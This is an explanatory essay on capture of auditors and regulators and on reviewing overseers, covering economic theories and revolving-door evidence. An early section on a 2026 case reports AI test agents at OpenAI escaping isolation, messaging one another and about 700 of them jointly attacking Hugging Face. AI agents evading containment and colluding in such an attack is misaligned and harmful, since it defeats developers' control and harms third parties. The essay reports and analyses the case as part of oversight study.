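# Capture of Auditors and Oversight Bodies, and the Review of Those Who Enforce and Criticise

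## What is capture, and what does it mean to review an overseer?

An overseer is any person or body that checks someone else on the public's behalf. Examples include accountants who examine company books, mine inspectors, drug regulators, courts, and journalists who look for what the others missed. Overseers make ordinary mistakes, but they can also come to serve someone other than the public. This is usually called capture, and it happens when a narrower interest causes a lasting shift in an overseer's decisions, away from the public interest and toward its own. Meta-review is the review of an overseer's findings, penalties or independence.

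The problem is at least as old as classical Athens, where every public officer faced an examination, the *euthyna*, at the end of their term. A board of ten accountants checked the public money the officer had handled. Ten "straighteners" appointed by the Council heard any other complaint about the officer's conduct, and could dismiss it or send it to the courts, where ordinary citizens sat as jurors. The straighteners could therefore err by clearing a corrupt official or by sending an honest one to trial. They were public officers too, so the rule, at least on its face, required them to be examined as well. Athens also examined officials before they took office, but that examination dealt with descent and character and hardly at all with skill.

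### One safety claim and the people who check it

A case from artificial intelligence shows who does what today. In July 2026, AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks with little human direction, escaped from a test at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. They attacked Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such experiments "under strict control and with constant oversight". The quoted words are the attorney general's summary of the assurance, which is the claim to check.

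OpenAI's own staff are the closest to it. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI developers, says that in-house teams usually assess what a model can do and how well the safeguards work, and that outsiders may supplement them. Staff see more than anyone else, but their employer often wants quick approval. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call this a structural conflict of interest and describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their questions or sign off early. In the Hugging Face case, the attorney general alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of the escape for weeks and that, by OpenAI's own account, it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days late.

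OpenAI then let in METR, a nonprofit evaluator. An evaluator is an outside organisation that tests AI systems or a developer's safety practices, with or without a fixed standard. Two METR staff and a contractor from the research organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. This bears only indirectly on the claim of strict control. OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's own inquiry or its planned repairs, and the three investigators did not check the statements in OpenAI's separate report, which they had not seen before publication.

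So METR's work was an evaluation, not quite an audit. An auditor checks conduct or claims against a stated standard and reports an opinion. To audit OpenAI's assurance, an auditor would have had to decide what "strict control" requires and then say whether OpenAI had met it.

Writers define even the term "third party" differently. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of people who audit algorithms, reserves it for auditors who have no contract with the company and calls paid contractors "second-party" auditors. Brundage and colleagues apply it more loosely, to outsiders who see confidential material on terms agreed with the developer. METR, which is unpaid but works on agreed terms, fits the looser definition better. Companies care about the label because it helps them sell their products. When the hiring-software firm pymetrics advertised a "third-party audit" that it had funded and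 its own employees had helped to write, other researchers protested in an open letter.

Someone also has to judge whether the evaluator is any good. Accreditation is a higher body's formal recognition that an auditor is competent and independent, and it barely existed for the most capable AI systems in 2026. In January, Brundage and colleagues were still urging the creation of an accreditation programme. In June, the European Commission asked experts in its *Call for participants* (2026) what independence and qualifications outside evaluators should have. Singapore had gone further. Its AI Verify Foundation, a subsidiary of a government agency, planned to start accrediting private testing firms in the third quarter of the year, according to GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026). An accreditor vouches for the tester, not the system being tested. On its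 *AI Tester Accreditation* page, the Foundation warns buyers that the scheme does not guarantee a safe system and that an assessment does not cover changes the developer makes afterwards.

An enforcer is a body that can impose a penalty, such as a fine, a ban or the loss of a licence. California splits that power between the attorney general, who sues, and the courts, which decide. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026. He wants orders to stop the alleged practices and $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026). Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, after disclosing 27 to the public. He also accuses the company of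 answering subpoenas with little beyond public information, blog posts and redacted letters, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). The court must test these allegations, and in doing so the judge oversees both the company and the attorney general who accuses it.

Critics stand outside this chain. They look for faults in someone else's work but have no power to punish. Some are still hard to ignore. Journalists at ProPublica analysed a commercial program that scored defendants on their risk of reoffending, and showed that it wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white ones. They didn't need anyone's permission to do this, but critics who work this independently usually lack inside access. A critic working from public material cannot easily tell whether a developer watched its experiments as closely as it said.

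### What an accuser must show

Any of these overseers might be captured, and people make the charge freely. Engstrom (2013), in *Corralling Capture*, described the idea as "much-abused" and pleaded for more rigour. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, tried to supply it. Capture, on their account, is regulation "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and toward the regulated industry, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". One soft ruling does not meet that description. Neither does a long run of soft rulings that the industry did nothing to obtain. They want an accuser to show:

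- a "defeasible" model of the public interest, that is, an account of what would have served the public, definite enough for an opponent to prove it wrong;
- a shift in policy away from that benchmark and toward the special interest;
- deliberate action by the special interest, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Accusers very often point out only that an industry benefited from a decision or had every reason to want it, without addressing deliberate action. Carpenter and Moss accept neither benefit nor motive as proof of capture. An industry can gain by coincidence, through officials' mistakes, or because a rule that is good for the public also suits the firms. Carpenter and Moss quote the economist Roger Noll, who observed that all regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some.

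One of their examples is a US workplace standard for cotton dust. In 1992 the economist W. Kip Viscusi noted that the large firms had stopped asking for changes once they had paid to comply, and inferred that they now valued the rule as a barrier to newcomers. He may be right, but rules also survive through inertia, because Congress finds it hard to change anything, or because voters like them, and his observation is consistent with all of these explanations. Carpenter and Moss are nearly as cautious about the Civil Aeronautics Board, a now-defunct agency that decided which airlines could enter the American market. They think it is probably the closest thing to a proven case of capture in the United States, but they still find the evidence of the airlines' own action and intent elusive.

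They concede that such a high bar will leave some real capture undiagnosed, but judge that over-diagnosis is at present the more common mistake. A high bar seems right for an accusation, but it also excludes some serious harm. Suppose an inspector gradually comes to share the firms' outlook through years of friendly contact, without any firm planning it. The public loses as much as it would from a deliberate campaign, yet the definition excludes this case. Carpenter and Moss accept this, counting a change in the climate of ideas as capture only if firms worked for it on purpose and the public was worse off. A finding of "no capture" therefore does not show that an overseer is serving the public well.

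Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when special interests have reduced the benefits of regulation but the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, and strong when the public would be better off if the regulation were scrapped or replaced entirely. Earlier theorists worried mostly about firms that acquire regulation to keep competitors out. Carpenter and Moss think the opposite worry has dominated recent decades. They call it "corrosive capture", in which firms get rules or enforcement weakened below what the law intended or the public interest requires. An auditor made lenient by capture would be an example.

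METR's investigation is a fair test case for Carpenter and Moss's standard. Wijk and colleagues say they knew their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected judgment calls in drafting, editing and redaction. OpenAI could redact non-public information, and its comments led to changes of emphasis and tone. There was therefore both pressure and action by the company. But nobody has shown what report the public should have had instead, or that METR's conclusions moved away from it, and the investigators stand by those conclusions. Under Carpenter and Moss's standard, this is a reason to look closely but falls well short of a finding of capture.

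### Leniency without capture

Suppose a mine inspector gives a firm a warning where the law called for a fine. A captured inspector might do that. So might an inspector who covers 300 mines with only one colleague, one who does not understand ventilation, or one who believes that warnings work better than fines. The decision looks the same in each case, so a reviewer needs a wider record to tell the causes apart.

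An underfunded inspectorate misses faults everywhere, including at firms with no influence, and should miss fewer when its budget grows. Incompetent inspectors make mistakes that serve no particular interest, and some of those mistakes hurt the firms. Inspectors who sincerely disagree with a policy of fines can give their reasons in public and apply them to friends and strangers alike. These signs are useful but not conclusive, because an industry may lobby the legislature to underfund the inspectorate, which makes the underfunding itself a means of capture.

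If Wijk and colleagues overlooked something important, lack of resources would be the first explanation to consider, before anything more troubling. They had more than a thousand extremely long transcripts to analyze, and they gave much of that work to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

### Who does the capturing

The industry being overseen is the most familiar captor. It usually wants leniency, which it can get through money, careers or habits of mind. Carpenter and Moss write mostly about industry but treat "industry" as shorthand, and their definition fits other captors with small changes.

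A political superior, such as a minister who controls an overseer's budget and appointments, can also capture it. The superior may want the overseer to be severe or lenient, depending on whether the company is an enemy or a friend. These cases are harder to judge, because an elected superior has a real claim to say what the public interest is. Carpenter and Moss think deregulation through "electorally sanctioned mechanisms" is less likely to be capture than deregulation that a regulator begins by itself. For example, a government that campaigned on fewer inspections and then orders fewer has changed policy, whereas ordering inspectors to stay away from one donor's factory is capture.

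Rivals and advocacy groups are the captors most likely to want too much severity. An established firm may welcome a costly rule that its smaller competitors cannot afford. Carpenter and Moss also mention labour unions and activists, who may value safety or the environment more than the public does. According to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), OpenAI has replied that California's suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. This is a complaint about unequal treatment, and to turn it into a charge of capture, OpenAI would have to say who wanted the severity and show what they did to get it. Critics who say a lenient regulator has been captured have the same burden of proof.

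### What a reviewer of overseers examines

Meta-review can examine an overseer's findings, penalties or independence. A reviewer of findings checks whether the overseer got the facts right, such as whether the 80-odd incidents in the California case really were losses of control. A reviewer of penalties takes the facts as given and considers whether the punishment fits them. At $2,500 a violation, the answer depends heavily on what the court counts as one violation. A reviewer of independence looks at the overseer's ties and terms of work. For example, METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000 by the investigators' estimate.

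A good result on one of these objects is weak evidence about the others. An evaluator can be wrong despite having no ties to anyone, or right despite depending on the company. A reviewer who checks only independence will therefore pass an evaluator who is honest but incompetent. Some fields have a meta-auditor, a standing body whose job is meta-review, and its mandate determines which of these objects it can examine and so what it can discover.

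A reviewer of any overseer should be able to catch both missed faults, where the overseer passes something bad, and false accusations, where it condemns something good. A reviewer who looks for only one kind of error pushes the overseer toward the other. Suppose an inspector visits 100 factories, 10 of them dangerous, and reports 8 of the dangerous ones and, by mistake, 5 of the safe ones. A reviewer then revisits only the factories that passed, so he finds the 2 missed faults and reprimands the inspector, but doesn't find the 5 false accusations. The next year the inspector reports anything doubtful, which includes all 10 dangerous factories and 30 safe ones. The reviewer now finds no missed faults and doesn't see the 30 false accusations. The opposite happens where only the accused may appeal. The reviewer then hears only from factories that the inspector has accused, which pushes the inspector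 to accuse too few, because an inspector who accuses nobody never loses an appeal.

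## Why would an overseer drift toward those it oversees?

One-sided review can make an inspector lenient even if no firm does anything to cause it. Theories of capture are mostly about influence that someone exerts, and they disagree about when it works. In some, an agency starts out tough and softens with age. In others, the agency suits the industry from the start, or leniency comes and goes with public attention. The disagreement matters to anyone setting up a new overseer, because an agency that softens with age will seem to work well in its early years, when people are deciding whether it does.

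### The ageing commission

The political scientist Marver Bernstein gave the best-known account of how regulators age in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955). He was writing about American bodies such as the Interstate Commerce Commission, which began regulating the railroads in 1887. In his account, a commission has a long gestation, during which a public grievance builds until Congress passes a law, usually a vague compromise. The young commission takes on the industry with zeal, but its inexperienced staff face experienced industry lawyers. Meanwhile, the reformers who fought for the law think they have won and stop paying attention. In maturity, the commission hears from the firms every day and from hardly anyone else, so it follows precedent and avoids quarrels. By old age, it mainly protects the industry's existing arrangements, until a scandal starts the process again.

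The firms don't have to do anything new for this to happen. They only have to keep turning up after everyone else has stopped.

Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, thought that the political scientists' account of industries gradually conquering their regulators was hardly a theory at all. It did not explain why only the industry could win over an agency, when the industry's customers also have an obvious interest in regulation. Nor did it explain why an industry strong enough to conquer an agency could not have prevented its creation. The history of the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) also seemed to contradict the idea of gradual conquest. The railroads supported the original act, which banned the selective discounts that were undermining their cartels, while later amendments, such as the one that let the ICC set maximum rates, seem to have suited them less. The ICC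 eventually regulated railroads, truckers and barge lines, which compete with one another, and the theory does not predict which of them would gain control.

Posner explained the decline of agencies differently. Legislators make laws by bargaining, and bargaining gets much harder as the number of bargainers grows, so a legislature cannot handle more business by adding members and delegates to agencies instead. It watches an agency closely while the agency's subject is fresh, and less closely as other problems pile up. This explanation also predicts that agencies get worse, but through neglect, which becomes capture only if some interest takes advantage of it. Posner admitted that the evidence might not be enough to tell the two explanations apart.

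In Weingast's (1978) "political cycles" model, politicians look after a large group of voters for as long as those voters care about the issue at elections. When the voters stop caring, producers dominate the agency, but a captured agency can recover when they start caring again. The agency's age has no effect in this model, so an old agency with an angry public behind it should be tougher than a young one that people have forgotten.

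### Small groups with large stakes

In *The theory of economic regulation*, the economist George Stigler (1971) argued that, as a rule, an industry obtains the regulation it is subject to, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He dropped the assumption that regulators start out independent of the industry.

Stigler's argument starts with whether objecting is worthwhile for an ordinary person. He estimated that America's oil import quotas cost consumers $5 billion or more a year, or roughly $25 for each of about 200 million people. Someone who gave up a day to study the quotas and write to Congress would probably have lost more than he could hope to recover, whereas a refiner with millions at stake could hire people to work on nothing else. Politicians respond to this difference. One who refuses favours to ten large industries makes ten organised enemies, each ready to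 pay for a more obliging successor, while the people he has protected mostly don't notice. In return for favours, industries provide votes and resources, including campaign contributions and jobs for party workers. Stigler suspected that so many politicians are lawyers because anyone can reward them by sending business to their firms, whereas a doctor in Congress would have to take bribes.

On this view, the agency does not drift toward the industry, because the industry gets the agency it wants at the start and keeps it until the balance of political support changes. Stigler thought that criticising the ICC for favouring railroads made as much sense as criticising a grocery chain for selling groceries. He argued that reformers could change the commission only by changing its political support and rewarding commissioners for something other than their services to the carriers.

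Stigler's evidence was weaker than his argument. He found that in the early 1930s states allowed heavier trucks where railroad hauls were long and trucks therefore competed less with trains. This could reflect the railroads' influence, but Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, report another explanation, which is that thinly populated states have long hauls and heavy trucks endanger fewer people there. Stigler himself called the results of his other test, on occupational licensing, "not robust". In the late 1970s and early 1980s, the US government deregulated airlines, trucking and natural gas, removing the kind of barrier to newcomers that industries were supposed to defend under Stigler's theory.

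The economist Sam Peltzman made Stigler's theory less absolute. *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) showed that the effort and expense of using politics limit both the size of the dominant group and how much it gains. Any transfer to the industry provokes opposition, so a regulator who wants support from both the industry and its customers will stop short of what the industry would choose. Suppose a monopolist with no costs makes the most money at a price of 50, where it sells 50 units and earns 2,500. At a price of 45 it sells 55 units and earns 2,475. The lower price costs the industry 1 percent of its profit and saves consumers 10 percent on every unit, so a regulator can gain a good deal of goodwill with little loss to the industry. By the same reasoning, a captured inspector would still issue some fines, so fines alone would not show that an inspector is independent.

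Peltzman's balance shifts whenever either side becomes stronger or weaker. Fifty years after Stigler's article, Peltzman offered a more modest version of its central claim. As Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports it, the industry's interest usually plays a prominent part in what an agency does, no matter who created the regulation. This version is compatible with Bernstein's account of commissions that the public created and the industry later took over.

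### The price of an honest report

A legislature that wants an honest agency cannot simply insist on one, because the agency knows things the legislature doesn't. Laffont and Tirole (1988) model this gap in knowledge in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*.

A monopoly firm knows whether its costs are high or low, but Congress does not. Congress therefore employs an agency to look for proof, which it sometimes finds. The agency cannot forge proof, but it can hide what it has found and report that the search failed. Without proof, Congress has to offer terms that a high-cost firm could survive on, and a low-cost firm that passes for a high-cost one keeps the difference. The low-cost firm would lose that difference if the agency reported proof of its costs, so it benefits when the agency hides it.

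The firm can reward silence with a future job, with friendship, by not criticising the agency in public, or through contributions to politicians who have influence over the agency. All of these are wasteful compared with cash, and cash is illegal and risky. Laffont and Tirole represent the waste with a number, λ. A benefit worth 1 to the agency costs the firm 1 + λ. The most the firm can deliver is therefore its stake divided by 1 + λ, and Congress has to offer at least as much for disclosure:

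reward for disclosure ≥ stake / (1 + λ)

If the firm's stake is 100 and λ is 1, the firm would spend up to 100 to give the agency something worth up to 50, so the reward must be at least 50. If stricter rules on gifts and jobs raise λ to 3, a reward of 25 is enough.

Congress can also make the agency's silence worth less to a low-cost firm by asking high-cost firms for smaller cost cuts. Suppose that a low-cost firm's costs start out 10 below a high-cost firm's, and that cutting costs by an amount *e* takes managerial effort worth *e*²/2. Congress asks a high-cost firm to cut its costs by 15 and pays it 112.5 for the effort. A low-cost firm posing as a high-cost one reaches the same target with a cut of 5, which takes effort worth 12.5, so it keeps 100. If Congress instead asks for a cut of 10 and pays 50, the disguised firm needs no effort and keeps 50, and the reward that Congress must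 offer the agency falls from 50 to 25. But a firm whose costs really are high then has less reason to cut them.

Nobody takes a bribe in the model's solution, but the public still pays through rewards for disclosure and undemanding contracts. Laffont and Tirole describe actual collusion as probably only the "tip of the iceberg", with the rules that exist to prevent it hidden underneath. This makes capture hard to investigate, because a search of an agency may find no favours even though the threat of them has shaped every contract it supervises. The firm doesn't necessarily gain from its power, since Congress's precautions leave it with less than it would have kept had it no influence over anyone.

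In the model, a large stake and good organisation are also not enough to give a group influence, contrary to Stigler. The agency's power lies in hiding information, so the group must also benefit from that. Consumers who want a monopoly to produce more do better when Congress knows the truth, so they have no reason to buy the agency's silence. Neighbours of a polluting monopoly, who want it to produce less, may gain from ignorance, because Congress then settles for lower output. The polluter and its neighbours can therefore both want the agency to keep quiet, although about different findings, and their pressures add up instead of cancelling out.

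Laffont and Tirole's model covers a single decision, so it contains no drift. It would produce drift if λ fell over the years, as it might when officials and managers get to know each other and favours become easier to give.

### Promises that nobody writes down

Laffont and Tirole assume that the firm and the agency can make a deal that both will keep, even though no court would enforce it. An official who hides evidence today in return for a job next year has to trust the firm to hire him, and once the evidence is hidden, the firm has an obvious reason to break its promise.

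In *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, De Chiara and Schwarz (2023) work out when the firm would keep its word. In their model, one firm deals with a long succession of officials. Each serves for one period, reports on whether a product is safe and then looks for work. An official who finds a danger can sometimes hide it, though doing so has some downside for him.

Suppose a firm promises an official a secret bribe for a favourable report. Once he has made the report, the firm gains nothing by paying, because the next official cannot see whether it paid. The official can foresee this, so he reports the danger. Paying in advance fails too, since an official who already has the money has no reason to go to the trouble of hiding anything. A job works better because other people can see who got it and can guess the salary. When a lenient official moves into a well-paid post, his successor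 learns that leniency is rewarded. The firm has a reason to keep its promise, because if it broke it, later officials would find out and report what they found.

The prospect of a later job at a firm can influence an official even if nobody offers him one, because he can see what happened to earlier officials. A whistleblower would then have no conversation to report, and the firm can say that it hired the official for his expertise, which may be true.

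The more a firm values future profit, the larger the salary premium it can credibly promise officials. In De Chiara and Schwarz's illustrative example, approval is worth 20 to the firm, half of the products are dangerous, an official can hide a danger one time in five, and hiding it costs him 0.5. A firm that values next period's profit at a tenth of this period's can credibly promise a premium of only about 0.2, which is too little to tempt anyone. If it values next period's profit at nine-tenths, it can promise about 2.8. The firms with the most influence are therefore those that expect to last a long time and to deal with the agency often.

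A blanket ban on joining the industry would end the bargain, but it would also waste any expertise the officials could bring to the industry. De Chiara and Schwarz usually prefer a ban that applies only to officials who reported no danger, so that a firm cannot reward silence with a job. If half the products are dangerous and an official's expertise is worth 2 to the industry, this conditional ban preserves an average of 1 per period that a blanket ban would lose. American procurement officials already face a rule of this kind. For a time, they may not accept pay from a contractor to whom they awarded a contract above a certain size.

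The conditional ban needs a clear line between favourable and unfavourable decisions. A decision to grant a patent is easy to classify, but it is hard to say whether a prosecutor who won a moderate fine was being soft. De Chiara and Schwarz also find that a firm might neglect safety on purpose, because a bad report would leave it free to hire the inspector. If officials could invent dangers, they might frame firms or extort money from them. Where the officials' expertise is very valuable to the industry, a cash bonus for unfavourable evidence can be the better policy.

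In De Chiara and Schwarz's analysis, as in Stigler's theory, capture doesn't grow over time, because the bargain is the same in every period. But a new agency has no former officials whose careers anyone could study, so it seems reasonable to expect the bargain to take some years to form.

*The Life Cycle of Regulatory Agencies* (Martimort, 1999) comes closer to deriving Bernstein's decline from a formal model. In the model, the same regulator and interest group deal with each other repeatedly, and the prospect of future favours sustains their bargain. The legislature can commit in advance to the firm's output, but not to the regulator's future rewards. According to De Chiara and Schwarz's summary, the planned output moves further from the efficient level over time.

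In Martimort's model, a restriction in year ten does more to prevent collusion than one in year one, because it reduces the gains that would have sustained a corrupt bargain in each of the nine years before it. The legislature therefore does best to save its heaviest restrictions for late in the relationship. These restrictions prevent collusion but also worsen the agency's results. An outsider would see an agency with tighter constraints and poorer results every year, much like Bernstein's old commission, even if no official had ever sold a decision. The decline is not inevitable, since the long-run outcome depends on how patient the legislature, the regulator and the firm are and on what each of them knows.

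### Relying on the firm's information

An agency can also drift without receiving or expecting any favour. *A theory of soft capture* (Agrell and Gautier, 2010) describes a regulator who has to give the government an estimate of a firm's costs. A good study is expensive, and the firm offers a free one that is less accurate in a way that benefits the firm. The government can see that it has received a report but cannot tell how good it is, so the regulator saves money by passing on the firm's version. The regulator and the firm both benefit without either promising the other anything.

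Keeping a regulator from relying on the firm's information can be expensive. Suppose the regulator's own study costs 10 and gives the right answer 90 percent of the time, while the firm's is right 70 percent of the time. If the government pays 10 for any report, the regulator does better to submit the firm's findings and keep the money. To get the regulator's own study, the government has to pay a bonus for correct answers. But the study makes a correct answer only 20 percentage points more likely, so the bonus must be at least 50 to make the effort worthwhile, and higher still if the firm might offer a bribe. If the firm's study were right 80 percent of the time, the bonus would have to be at least 100. At some point a sensible government accepts the firm's figures instead. A firm that understands this will make its information just accurate enough that checking it doesn't seem worthwhile.

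Agrell and Gautier's most extreme example is the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety in the United States. Between 1971 and 2004, the workforce it covered grew from 58 million to 115 million, while its staff fell from 2,300 to 2,100. It relied heavily on standards that trade and professional associations had written. When it regulated vinyl chloride in 1974, it used industry consultants' estimate that compliance would cost $1 billion. The actual cost was about $228 million to $278 million. In Sweden, the electricity regulator endorsed the industry association's own rules on service interruptions in 2001. When parliament later pressed it to write independent rules, its proposal drew on the structure and amounts in the industry's version.

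This kind of dependence should deepen when an industry's technical staff grows faster than the agency's. It may also reinforce itself, because an agency that stops doing its own studies will probably lose the people who know how to do them, and in the model the firm supplies decent information only because the regulator could otherwise produce something better. The OSHA record only partly fits this, since Agrell and Gautier see signs that industry estimates became more accurate over the years.

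A regulator may also accept the firm's figures to avoid a fight. A firm that has supplied a detailed study is well placed to attack any decision that departs from it, and an official hoping for reappointment may not want the publicity. Agrell and Gautier discuss the economist Clare Leaver's finding that, under American state utility commissions, firms earned more where regulators served shorter terms. One would expect the opposite if officials simply softened the longer they stayed.

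### Shared outlook and status

The law professor James Kwak described another route, which he called "cultural capture", in a chapter of the volume edited by Carpenter and Moss. His main example was financial regulation before the 2008 crisis. He argued that regulators more readily accept opinions from people they regard as their own kind, people whose status they respect, and people they know. A bank supervisor may have studied the same economics as the bankers, admire their success and talk to them every week, but he has probably never met the borrowers. When a question is complicated and both sides have a respectable argument, shared background, admiration and familiarity can decide it, and the supervisor will sincerely believe that he has judged the question on its merits.

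A regulator who comes round to the bankers' view may be right, since bankers know a lot about banking and he might simply have learned something from them. Cultural capture is therefore easy to allege but very hard to prove. Carpenter and Moss's test also requires purpose, and an invitation to a conference is weak evidence of that.

If contact causes drift, the effect should grow with the number of years an inspector spends with the same firms, and rotating inspectors should reduce it. But rotation does nothing against the bargain that De Chiara and Schwarz describe. Their officials already serve only one period, and the bargain survives because each newcomer can see how the last one fared. If Leaver's finding generalises, short terms could also cause a different kind of drift by keeping officials anxious about their next appointment.

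### When the theories predict no drift

In the simplest case, the firm does not benefit from the overseer's silence. In Laffont and Tirole's model, this happens if Congress can do without the firm and is willing to shut it down whenever its costs are high. A low-cost firm then gains nothing by posing as a high-cost one, so it has no reason to buy the overseer's silence. But the threat of a shutdown must be credible, which is difficult if the firm supplies a city's electricity.

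Rewards also become less effective when dealings are rare or evidence is hard to hide. De Chiara and Schwarz treat long gaps between meetings as equivalent to impatience. In the same example as before, the firm values next year's profit at nine-tenths of this year's. If hiding a danger costs the official 0.5, the promise of a job stops working only when the firm and the agency meet as rarely as once every 15 years. If hiding it costs him 2, perhaps because a second office holds a copy of the evidence, the promise stops working when they meet once every four years.

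Stigler's theory predicts much less industry influence where the opposing side is also organised. He expected a small occupation to have trouble obtaining a licensing law if a few large employers would bear the cost, and he found that states with more livestock relative to their rural population, where veterinarians had a well-defined set of customers, licensed veterinarians later. Watchdog groups might provide similar opposition on behalf of a dispersed public. In Weingast's model, voters can counter industry influence themselves, but only while they keep voting on the issue.

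Removing one route to capture leaves the others open. A firm too impatient for anyone to believe its promises can still give the agency a free, slightly misleading study, because that requires no promise. Soft capture loses its appeal only when the regulator can cheaply do accurate work of its own or the government can tell a good report from a bad one.

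## How good is the evidence that overseers soften over time?

Bernstein based his account of the ageing commission on history, and most of the formal models that followed contain no data. Researchers have since tested the idea on patent examiners, bank supervisors, auditors and several kinds of inspector. The prospect of a job with a firm might bend an overseer's decisions, and so might long contact with the firm. These two effects are easy to confuse, but only the second would be softening over time, because the prospect of a job could sway him in his first month. The evidence on jobs is fairly strong, though it supports only part of the usual complaint. The evidence on long contact is thin and inconsistent.

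### The prospect of a job

The best data on how job prospects affect overseers come from the US Patent and Trademark Office. Each application goes to a unit that specialises in its technology, and the unit assigns it roughly at random to an examiner, who decides whether to grant a patent. Supervisors have to approve the decision but seldom check it closely. Most inventors apply through law firms, which like to hire examiners. After two years in the office an examiner earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while one with a law degree can start at a firm on up to $160,000.

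*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) covers about 1.02 million patent applications from 2001 to 2015, linked to the examiners who decided them and the law firms that later hired some of those examiners. Overall, 63 percent of the applications were granted. After allowing for differences between examiners and between firms, the grant rate was 8.5 percentage points higher when the firm later hired the examiner. The gap was as high as 11.9 points in looser comparisons.

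Several other results make it unlikely that examiners approve more of a future employer's applications, and want to work there, simply because they admire its work. Examiners who left were more lenient, by about 5 points, toward other firms in the same ZIP code as their future employer, where they might have ended up instead. The gap in favour of the future employer averaged 7.4 points in years of weak private job growth and 16 points in years of strong growth. Patents that went to future employers later received 21 to 27 percent fewer citations from other patents, which suggests that examiners were approving weaker applications.

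All of this can happen without a secret deal because, as Tabakovic and Wollmann point out, an examiner may avoid annoying someone he is about to ask for a favour. Examiners who leave for law firms usually do so after only a few years, so their behaviour isn't evidence that overseers soften over time.

At the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American securities markets, the lawyers who left for private practice look tougher, if anything. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31 percent of them left for private law firms. The study counted lawyers as tougher if they collected more money, brought in criminal prosecutors or charged the company's chief executive. Lawyers who went to firms that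 often defend clients against the SEC had been tougher on all three measures. Joining a firm at the 75th percentile of this specialisation, rather than the median firm, was associated with 28 percent higher damages and about a 7 percent higher likelihood both of criminal proceedings and of charges against the chief executive.

This makes sense if defence firms want lawyers who know how the SEC builds a hard case, since the best way to show that knowledge is to build one. But deHaan and colleagues also found weaker results, on some measures, among lawyers who worked in Washington and among those who joined firms that already had many former SEC staff. Connections may matter more in those places.

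A more serious limitation is that the data start only when the SEC files a civil suit, so they would miss a lawyer who did a firm a favour by dropping an investigation before then. Michael Smallberg of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, raised this objection in The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*, saying his group had found contacts between current and former staff long before any litigation. deHaan and colleagues accept the limitation, but they tried an indirect check. They reasoned that lawyers can't easily drop a heavily publicised case and would have to do any favours through milder charges. They found no sign of such favours, but this is a weak test of what happens in cases that get no publicity.

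Credit ratings help explain why the patent and SEC results differ. *The Job Rating Game* (Kempf 2019) studied 24,406 ratings of securitised debt by 245 analysts at the rating agency Moody's from 2000 to 2009. A separate team at Moody's revises ratings after they are issued, so Kempf could measure each analyst's accuracy by the size of the later corrections. Analysts one standard deviation more accurate than their peers were 78 percent (5.5 percentage points) more likely to get a job at a prestigious investment bank that underwrote such debt. When their chances of being hired rose by one standard deviation, analysts also became 38 to 44 percent more accurate. However, analysts who had been optimistic about a particular bank's deals were more likely to be hired by that bank.

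*Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) found similar favouritism using other agencies' ratings as a benchmark. Analysts about to change jobs gave inflated ratings to their future employers but not to the other firms they rated. The effect was modest, roughly a tenth of a standard deviation according to Tabakovic and Wollmann.

These studies conflict less than they seem to. An overseer who wants to be hired has reason to do the job well in general but go easy on one prospective employer. The patent examiners also fit this pattern. Patents granted by examiners who later left received 6 to 9 percent more citations than those granted by their colleagues, except for patents granted to the examiners' future employers. The SEC study mostly measured general toughness, so it could easily have missed such favours. An overseer's average record can therefore look excellent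 even when the few decisions that concern a future employer are bad.

Kempf's results also suggest that banning analysts from all moves to investment banks would weaken their incentive to do good work, while banning them only from joining banks whose deals they recently rated would weaken it less. Eckstein, Granov and Shillo (2026) complain in *Leave the Door Open?* that people debating the revolving door still treat it as a single practice.

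Attitudes may be a poor guide to how overseers behave. Makkai and Braithwaite's *In and Out of the Revolving Door* (1992) studied Australian nursing-home inspectors and found that three things people call capture were separate: identifying with the industry, sympathising with homes that struggle to meet the standards, and lacking toughness. Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry had less tough attitudes, and those who hoped for an industry job were more likely to identify or sympathise with it. But neither their attitudes nor their past and hoped-for jobs did much to explain how tough they actually were with the homes.

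Makkai and Braithwaite also found that tougher inspectors were more likely to leave over time. An inspectorate could therefore soften even if no individual inspector changed. Suppose an agency starts with equal numbers of tough and soft inspectors. If 20 percent of the tough ones and 10 percent of the soft ones leave each year, and half of all recruits are tough, the agency will eventually have two soft inspectors for every tough one. Rotating inspectors among sites would not prevent this.

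### The same inspector, again

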